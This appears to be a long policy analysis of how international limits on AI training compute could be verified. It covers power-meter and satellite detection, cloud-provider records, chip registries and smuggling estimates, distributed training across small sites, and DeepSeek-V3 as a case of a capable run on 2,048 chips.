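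|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 MW | 90,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | At least 96% caught |
| 50% | 50 MW | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | All caught, with unrelated work as the other half |
| 20% | 20 MW | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | All caught, with other training as the rest |
| 3.3% | 3.3 MW | 3,300 | 10²⁵ | Not tested |
| 1.25% | 1.25 MW | 1,250 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Treated as innocent background |

The 20% row, the smallest share tested, is weaker evidence than it looks because the tracker may have responded partly to other training jobs. As the main run shrank, the simulation gave the freed power to the eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, so that each had 10% of the load. Those jobs have their own rhythms, which the tracker could have picked up. The 50% result is less ambiguous because the other half of the load was unrelated work, but it comes from a separate test that used three classifiers instead of the tracker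 alone. Two combined the tracker's score with other features, and the third used only the shape of the power trace. On this evidence, a single meter on a 100 MW site would probably detect a 50 MW run and may well detect a 20 MW run.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size used in several of the thresholds discussed so far, could take up only 3.3% of the site for 100 days. Its power draw would swing regularly by about 1 MW, which a decent meter can easily register. But permitted jobs of a similar size swing in the same way, so if the operator may run small training jobs, a longer recording or a better meter won't distinguish a forbidden 3 MW run from an allowed one.

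A small training run would be easier to detect than the table suggests if the site otherwise runs only inference. Kimpson and colleagues modelled inference as one large, noisy installation, but real sites run many independent servers whose fluctuations partly cancel, so the background would be smoother than in their model.

Because the floor is a share of the site's load, it also rises in FLOP with the size of the site. At New Carlisle, 20% of the load is about 200 MW, enough for 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. More meters would lower the floor. If a 100 MW site were divided into 20 halls of 5 MW, each with its own meter, 20% of one hall's load would be 1 MW, enough for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A run spread over several halls would produce the same rhythm at the same moments on each meter, so a monitor could add the readings together, as seismologists do with an array of sensors.

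More meters bring more false alarms. A monitor would need to restart the day-long test regularly to catch runs that begin later. If it did so every day at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 20 meters would produce about seven false alarms a year. Inspectors who already have access to the building could handle that many.

### Why the meter cannot measure the run

The meter can show that training is going on, but not how much. It might seem easy to work out the amount of computation from the energy used:

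energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The energy a chip uses per operation varies, so a given energy reading is consistent with many different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found a 25-fold range, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the precision of the numbers. Even at a fixed precision of 16 bits, the energy varied by a factor of two with the values the chip was multiplying.

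They then calculated how much hidden computation a monitor could not rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed. With only a power meter and confirmation that the declared work ran, the upper limit was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because the chips run faster on less precise numbers than on the declared kind. They also constructed a schedule that hid 0.41, though an operator may not be able to reach the upper limit in practice. If the monitor can repeat the declared work under observed conditions and has other strict checks, the limit falls to 0.059.

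The 100 MW site could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at peak speed. Even 5.9% of that is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times a 10²⁵ threshold. These figures are for one older chip, so a modern site may differ. But a monitor enforcing a FLOP limit at a large site will need records from the operator as well as an energy total.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

Any regular rhythm can trigger the tracker, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their three classifiers on five loads that were not training, including a repetitive scientific calculation, a power controller's on-off cycle, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only for irregular inference like that in the simulation. Bulk inference, such as running a model over a large set of test questions overnight, may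 have a cycle similar to training's.

Some of these false leads should fade at a large site. The oscillation they measured in an A100's power controller is independent on each chip, so the combined oscillation of 10,000 chips is only about 100 times larger, while the rhythm of a synchronous run grows 10,000-fold. For the other false leads, they suggest keeping a list of known innocent rhythms for each facility, like the lists gravitational-wave observatories keep for their own equipment. A monitor would need site access to compile the list and would have to update it whenever the operator changed machines.

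The larger gap is the lack of measurements. The training part of the simulation uses published figures, and its creators reported that its output looked like public power traces, but they could not test it in detail because data centre operators keep their readings private. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Experiments on one chip can't fill the gap, because the deep swing in power appears only when many chips wait for one another. On a single A100, the training cycle changed the power by a few watts out of 370.

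Equipment between the chips and the meter could also weaken the signal. Grid operators dislike loads that swing by megawatts every second, and data centres may install batteries or other devices to smooth the load. The simulations did not include a device large enough to flatten it completely. A monitor could place a meter between the chips and such a device, which is another reason for an agreement to allow meters inside the building.

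A test on a real cluster would settle many of these questions and would not need a treaty. A company or government laboratory could put a suitable meter on a few thousand chips and record some weeks of known training and inference. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which could be used for this test.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods rely on detecting the heavy, synchronised calculation of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks, has much less of it. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the computing.

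Suppose that generating attempts takes 80% of the computing in a reinforcement learning run. A run on half of the 100 MW site would then have a training rhythm in only 10 MW, or 10% of the total load, which is below the smallest share in the simulations. If the same chips alternate between attempts and updates, the rhythm would come and go. The other 40 MW would be inference, and power measurements can't show whether a model's answers go to customers or back into training. Kimpson's comparison with declared work has the same difficulty, since the attempts may match the work that the operator declared.

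None of the four detection studies describes a test on reinforcement learning. The closest test is a simulated run in which the chips were only loosely synchronised, and the three classifiers caught 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings. That run was training throughout, so a reinforcement learning run made up mostly of inference could be harder to detect. Probes on individual chips might do better if the updates take place on a separate group of chips, because a probe there would register ordinary training. A monitor would still see only the updates and underestimate the run's size by the computing spent on generating attempts.

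This makes a FLOP threshold hard to enforce with sensors alone. An agreement could require operators to declare how much computing they use to generate attempts, but someone would have to check the records or interview the people who keep them.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips, so the company that owns the data centre could monitor their training runs. It is better placed to do this than an outside inspector because it can trust the readings from the chips' sensors. A customer controls its own software but not the machines or the software that manages them. Rahman and Tajdari's method could therefore work for cloud providers without new hardware.

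The provider also knows how much computing a customer rents, which a power meter cannot measure. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours. A rental that large stands out on a bill, even if it uses only a small share of the building's power. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers could work out the type of a workload and the amount of computing it uses from non-confidential information, most of which they already have.

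A customer might split a run to keep each part below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* considers a range of such cases and concludes that providers could probably detect them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips. Providers would also have to share what they find, because a company that hosts one part of a run cannot know about the others. The parts would still be large, since even an eighth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes a million chip-hours.

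The main obstacle is that providers have little duty to look. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that American cloud companies have no binding obligation to verify their customers' identities or report them to the government. The companies probably know their largest customers, but CNAS considers this informal awareness a poor substitute for a system of verification and reporting.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the cluster could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. It would need only a few megawatts, too little for the satellite method to find reliably, and the public learned of it from journalists. The data centre's owner would have known the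 customer, the number of chips and the length of the rental from the start.

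## Many small sites and the count of the world's chips

A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer uses because it owns the chips. Governments could get a similar view of computing worldwide by making owners register their AI chips. The strictest published plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents into a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly 16 kW, about 600 times less than the 10 MW sites that satellites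 can reliably find.

### A limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first because those could break the ban soonest. The table compares their registration deadlines with the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations at peak speed, and gives their ratings of three ways one country could check another's declarations.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed | Registration deadline | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records |
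|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | No use | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 | No use | No use | Very useful |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 | No use | No use | Very useful |

Each deadline falls at about the time when a cluster of that size, running at peak speed, could first reach the ban threshold. Real chips run well below peak speed, so real clusters would get there later. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100-equivalents would need 5.7 years.

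Below 1,000 chips, only the supply-chain records keep their top rating. Scher and colleagues rate the same records only "somewhat useful" when a government is looking for clusters of 100 chips or fewer on its own territory. This is odd because a government can demand complete sales records at home, while foreign inspectors might be able to check only samples. The ratings may differ because a foreign monitor mainly worries about secret state projects, which buy in bulk.

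An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gave countries only 120 days to register everything above the limit, and its annotations call many of the numbers best guesses. Two years is more realistic for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Most AI chips sit in a small number of large facilities, so Scher and colleagues expect countries to register most chips quickly, even if most clusters take much longer.

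### Why count chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, makes the argument for tracking chips. It considers a state that wants 100,000 H100s for a forbidden run and divides them among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. A state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, according to the study. At 35% utilisation, one site could do 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and all 20 together could do 3 × 10²⁶ if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency. The study's example allows for a 30% increase in cost, which a government could easily afford.

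Clymer's test had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show whether satellites can find a 6 MW site. A monitor might find some of the 20 sites, but it would need to find enough of them, and link them to each other, to show that a large run was under way.

Searching for buildings also has a practical drawback, because a rule for all data centres above 5 MW would cover many with no AI chips. Over 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, according to a 2024 estimate that the study cites, though AI's share has probably grown since then. Some of the data centres covered would run classified government networks. States would resist inspections there, even though inspectors would only want to know whether AI chips were present and what the chips were doing.

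Advanced chips are easier to track from manufacture onward, because fewer than 20 factories make them. The study still recommends monitoring data-centre construction. It accepts that monitoring buildings alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies have less reason to hide and the state has more power to inspect.

### Training over slow links

A 16-chip limit on its own would make sense if small clusters could not work together. The constant exchange of results in an ordinary training run needs links of 400 gigabits a second or more, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if computers with typical home connections trained a 671-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

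Distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model, gets around this by making the exchanges rarer and smaller. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After many batches, the sites average their changes and continue training from the average. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, researchers cut the traffic 500-fold this way with only a small loss of performance.

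The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work, with more waste as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect on the result as dividing the computing by 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single site to train an equally good model. Small sites also face a memory problem, since each normally has to hold a complete copy. They can share one copy instead, but then they have to exchange more data.

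Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In one, a single developer trains across several clusters, as Google did for its Gemini models over its own fast network. In the other, volunteers or small companies pool their computers. Kryś and her colleagues expect both arrangements to make training harder to detect and to shut down.

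Most of the public evidence about training over slow links comes from runs by volunteers. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model whose results were published in 2026, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. None of these runs would have broken the draft agreement's ban, but the margin is thin. The fastest active network that Epoch AI found sustained 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, which would take it past 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days.

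Volunteer runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest ordinary runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, volunteers would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips and, to a lesser extent, because of slow connections. A government with a hidden stock of chips would already have enough of them, so Epoch AI's doubts about volunteers give a treaty monitor little reassurance.

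### MIRI's simulation

The first draft of the agreement forbade a network of small sites. Its 16-chip limit applied to any chips "networked to perform workloads together", and to any chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second. The drafters chose 25 gigabits because home connections are much slower and seemed impractical for training. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges, an owner caught with one small site could deny that it was part of a larger network.

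Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested that assumption with a simulator built on published experiments. The simulated operator could use at most 16 H100-equivalents per site and train for up to 740 days, with sites connected at 100 megabits a second, 250 times slower than the drafters' limit.

Rahman takes the 740-day limit from a formula for the longest run worth doing. Beyond that length, someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake a slow run:

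longest useful run (years) = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Each term is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows in a year. At today's factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the formula gives a limit of 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that the agreement would cut these factors to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which raises the limit to 740 days. So an agreement that slows AI progress would also make long secret runs more worthwhile, and a longer run needs fewer chips to do the same amount of computation.

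The table gives the cheapest networks that Rahman's simulator found before MIRI changed the agreement. The last column gives the size of a well-designed single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run at one site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the draft agreement's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, a threshold in EU law | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
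| 3.8 × 10²⁵, the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, a threshold in Californian law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Two sites and $1.6 million would be enough to break the agreement's ban. The 34 sites in the second row would together draw about half a megawatt, and none would use more power than a small shop.

Networks with more sites lose more of their computing because the copies of the model drift apart. Two sites keep about 80% of their computing, and 625 sites keep about 15%. Small sites also hold small models, and at this scale the operator would train them on far more data than is useful. A network that performed 10²⁶ operations would therefore produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training run.

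Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", but the last column of his table doesn't support this, because it ends at about a third of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. He argues that the quality adjustment is too harsh when an operator overtrains a model moderately, since developers often do so on purpose to make the model cheaper to run. But the 10²⁶ network overtrains its model about 50-fold, which is well beyond moderate. His conclusion about the legal thresholds is much better supported than his conclusion about capability.

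The bigger networks are also far outside what anyone has tried. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more sites. He says the precise values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. After he had built the first version of the simulation, he could check it against Covenant-72B, which did better than several of his assumptions. The simulation also assumes, optimistically, that the operator never runs out of good training data and that all sites finish their work at the same moment.

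Rahman notes that someone training in secret might prefer a six-month run to a two-year one, because every extra month brings another chance of discovery. In six months, the 34-site network could do only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the EU threshold but above the draft agreement's ban.

### The memory limit

The simulation exposed a weakness in limiting only speed. Some chips have so much memory for their speed that a site could hold over three times as much memory as 16 H100s and stay below the limit. More memory allows a larger model at each site and reduces waste. In April 2026, MIRI therefore extended the agreement to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research computers with four to eight chips are well below this limit.

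MIRI said that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full report a month later kept the factor of five but put the extra cost at roughly 50% for a 10²⁵ FLOP model. The smaller figure fits the number of sites better. A site of memory-heavy chips could previously have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, but it can now have about a third of that, and so about a third of the chips. Five times as many sites with a third of the chips each would need about 1.6 times as many chips in all.

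An extra 50% would not deter a government. The additional sites are a bigger problem for it, because each is another place that could be noticed. Suppose a monitor has an independent 1% chance of noticing each site. It would have a 29% chance of noticing at least one of 34 sites, and an 82% chance with 170. If the chance for each site is only 0.1%, these figures fall to 3% and 16%.

Because a 16-chip cluster is legal, an inspector who finds one would still need evidence on the spot that ties it to others. Rahman says that training runs using newer methods can continue after losing some sites, so he recommends inspecting a whole suspected network at once.

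MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and that some of the technicians would reveal it. That is plausible for the largest run in the table, which would need about 23,500 sites (five times 4,706). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only a handful, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A small network could therefore break the agreement's own ban more easily than the other limits.

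Random inspections would not find many hidden sites either. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out on each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Eighteen random visits among a million buildings would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching at least one of 170 hidden sites. Inspectors would need a tip, a purchase record or some other reason to choose an address.

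Internet traffic is a poor source of such reasons because the simulated sites exchange less than 40 megabits a second, below the average American household's upload speed, and encryption hides the contents. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very unlikely to work against any operator.

A cap on connection speeds would hurt a network much more. In the simulation, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. But Rahman rejects caps on the public internet, because they would slow everyone else's connection and a determined state could get around them.

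Caps look more practical at registered sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes restricting the data going in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can send text answers to users but can't exchange training updates. Only the site's operator would bear the cost. But Rahman's prices are for 16-chip sites, so they don't show how low the cap would have to be at a larger site.

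### How many chips are missing?

If small sites can combine, the number of chips outside the register matters more than the size of any one building. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI assigned 15.7 million of these to named companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million (22%) to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, and they expect about a million to remain, which is their bound on the largest hidden cluster. They don't show how they get from 4.5 million to one million, so the bound is a judgement. Because distributed training can pool chips from many places, the bound is best read as a limit on all the chips in a secret programme.

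The figure of 15.7 million chips is an estimate. For Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI combined Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and spending figures. Nvidia has said, for example, that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. The resulting dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, records who owns chips, not who uses them, but it is a good guide to where most of the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a monitor could begin with requests to those five companies.

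The count of the world's chips is much less reliable for the last few per cent. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from its "other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the total. That is as large as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing. The percentage implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so their 20.2 million "chips" are probably H100-equivalents too. Their citation is dated 2025, which suggests that their figures predate the correction. If so, the 3.36 million would fall to about 2.4 million.

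Smuggled chips account for some of the rest. Since American export rules bar the sale of the best AI chips to China, buyers there obtain some through intermediaries. Estimates of the number have risen:

- CNAS (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.
- Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the total was probably between 100,000 and a million H100s.
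- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000.

Epoch AI found direct evidence, in indictments and investigative reporting, of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, which is close to the bottom of its range. The rest of its estimate covers undetected smuggling, so it depends much more on assumptions.

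Trade statistics offer a partial check because the exporting and importing countries record each shipment separately. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $500,000 for 16 chips, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s, or fewer if smugglers charged a premium. The route through Malaysia could therefore account for a good part of the documented cases but only a small part of the median estimate.

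The smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million that belong to other owners. Epoch AI describes the 300,000 documented chips as roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which puts that legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The count for China is close to this, at 1.12 million, so it seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI added them to its ownership data only on 30 April 2026. Subtracting both the million-chip error and the median smuggling estimate from 3.36 million leaves about 1.7 million with smaller companies and unknown buyers. This rough subtraction supports Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that the missing stock is on the order of a million.

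### What a gap in the count could train

The table converts gaps of different sizes into training runs of 100 days at 35% utilisation. The last column divides the result by six, which is Epoch AI's naive estimate of the efficiency loss when 10,000 sites train one model.

| Chips outside the count | H100-equivalents | FLOP at one site | FLOP after a sixfold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 20.2 million | 202,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
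| Median smuggling estimate | 660,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% of 20.2 million | 1.01 million | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All chips without a named owner | 4.5 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

A count of the world's chips that was 99% complete would be very hard to achieve, and the missing 1% could still do nine times the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in 100 days at a single site. Spread over thousands of sites, the same chips could do about one and a half times GPT-5's estimated training compute in that time.

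To rule out a 10²⁴ FLOP run by counting chips alone, a monitor could miss no more than about 330 H100-equivalents, or one in 60,000. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it could miss 3,300, or one in 6,000. No count based on revenue and analysts' estimates can come near that accuracy, and it would probably be hard to reach even with a physical inventory of 20 million chips.

These figures assume that one operator controls all the missing chips. But the chips belong to many owners, and many are probably broken or sitting in universities, small companies and warehouses. A private group would find it very hard to gather 200,000 chips from these sources without attracting attention. A government could do it more easily with chips already on its territory, so smuggled chips matter more than their share of the total would suggest. Knowing roughly how many chips are in China would not tell a monitor how they are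 being used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't learn how China uses its computing power without requiring sellers and cloud companies to identify their customers.

A gap of a given percentage also represents more computing power each year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI in October 2026, and shipments of Google's chips through the supplier Broadcom reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 1% of it would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

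### New chips and old ones

Monitors have a good chance of tracking chips that have not been made yet. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft say that only two or three plants probably support the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those plants need. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these few places could record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, but people would then lose all the harmless uses of new chips.

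China has its own producer, Huawei, which inspectors would also have to cover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, going by the chips' rated speed. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. The agreement would need Chinese consent for inspectors at Huawei's factories and American consent for visits to Nvidia's customers.

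New chips could also help report their locations. In one proposal, a server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location down. If many chips stopped answering, that would itself be a warning. Rahman considers a chip registry with this kind of check highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states.

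None of this works on chips bought before tracking began. Those chips have no built-in location checks, and Rahman says nobody can add the checks later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Sales records may name the first buyer but not the current owner. Newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips in one run, so an operator could add old unregistered chips to new registered ones and pass a threshold without the regulator noticing.

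Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a problem to solve once, at the start of an agreement. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the hidden stock can't grow, and the monitor has to find only chips that existed on the first day. The hidden chips would also wear out, usually within a few years. But the agreement would slow the improvement of chips, so old ones would stay useful for longer.

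The size of that one-time problem depends on when tracking begins. At the present rate of growth, each year of delay multiplies the stock of untracked chips by about 2.5. If production kept growing at that rate after tracking began, the untracked chips would make up about 40% of the total after one year and about 16% after two, though they could still perform as many FLOP as before.

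## A capable model trained on 2,048 chips

A few thousand chips missing from the world count could be enough to train a capable model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best American models of the time. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The company's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), repeats the number and contrasts it with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in clusters at Google, Meta, xAI and others.

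### The size of the run

The cluster had 256 servers with eight chips each, according to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*. DeepSeek counted 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. It added 119,000 for training on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant. The total of 2.79 million chip-hours comes to 57 days on 2,048 chips.

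*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 calculates as fast as an H100 and is slower only at exchanging data, so each H800 counts as one H100-equivalent. At 35% utilisation, 2.79 million chip-hours give 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European Commission's other formula, six times parameters times tokens, provides a check. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general model of the resources needed for training and estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the reported hours.

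This agreement does not rule out misreporting. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted DeepSeek's figures. Anyone can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count and chip-hours come from the company. Even if the true number of chip-hours was three times the reported figure, the run would have needed about 6,100 chips and 6 MW over the same 57 days, which is still below the 10 MW satellite floor.

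At the reported size of 2,048 chips, the cluster drew about 2 MW, or 2.7 MW at the higher published figure of 1.3 kW per chip. The largest data centre that Clymer's satellite program missed drew 3.2 MW. Inside a declared 100 MW data centre, the run would have used 2% of the power, a tenth of the smallest share in the power-meter simulations.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that V3's level of capability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and Karpathy thought V3 looked like the stronger model. A monitor using Llama as a guide in 2024 would have searched for 16 MW sites.

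The savings came from several methods. Mixture-of-experts designs get more performance out of each FLOP. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also credits partial use of 8-bit numbers and custom software. Export rules had limited the speed of the H800's connections, and the software DeepSeek's engineers wrote made up for part of that loss.

V3 was impressive for its date, though Patel and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, which it beat, was already seven months old. V3 shows what 2,048 chips could do at the end of 2024, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable.

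### What the figure leaves out

Much of the excitement about V3 concerned its training cost, which DeepSeek calculated as $5.6 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared this to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. The figure excludes salaries, data, the purchase of the chips and all earlier experiments. One of V3's main innovations, a more compact way of storing the text the model has already read, took a team several months to develop.

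Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Many of the others were probably H20s, a slower version for the Chinese market. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion. These are outside estimates, but even if they are several times too high, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 were a small part of DeepSeek's supply.

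Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that other developers also use most of their compute outside the final run. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI compared reported compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models each released about a quarter later. If DeepSeek also used most of its compute outside the final run, its research and development for V3 took at least twice the compute of that run, or more than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

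The extra computing for experiments would help a monitor who tracks chip sales or spending more than one who relies on satellite images. The 20,000 H800s and H100s would draw about 20 MW if they were all in one place, twice the satellite detection floor. But Patel and colleagues describe the stock as somewhat spread out geographically, and researchers can run many small experiments on separate clusters.

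A developer who copies V3 would also need fewer experiments than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek published its methods and others don't have to repeat all of its preliminary research. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy any improvement almost immediately.

DeepSeek also never hid its existence. It held recruitment events at leading Chinese universities, and analysts had written about it for months before V3 made it famous. V3 shows that a capable run can be too small for satellites to find reliably, but not whether a secret run of that size would stay secret. Patel and colleagues put the company's staff at about 150. In the simple model of informants used earlier, the chance of at least one informant among 150 people is 14% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking, and 78% if each has a 1 in 100 chance.

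Export controls may have constrained DeepSeek even though V3 succeeded. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that money has never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The paper concludes from V3 that hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. Both can be right, because a developer short of chips can still train good models, but fewer of them and later.

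### The models that followed

DeepSeek's 2025 releases used little additional pre-training. V3.1, V3.2 and the reasoning model R1 kept V3's design, according to The Decoder. According to an independent web summary titled *DeepSeek V4*, V3.2 added 943.7 billion tokens of pre-training. By the formula, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of V3's total.

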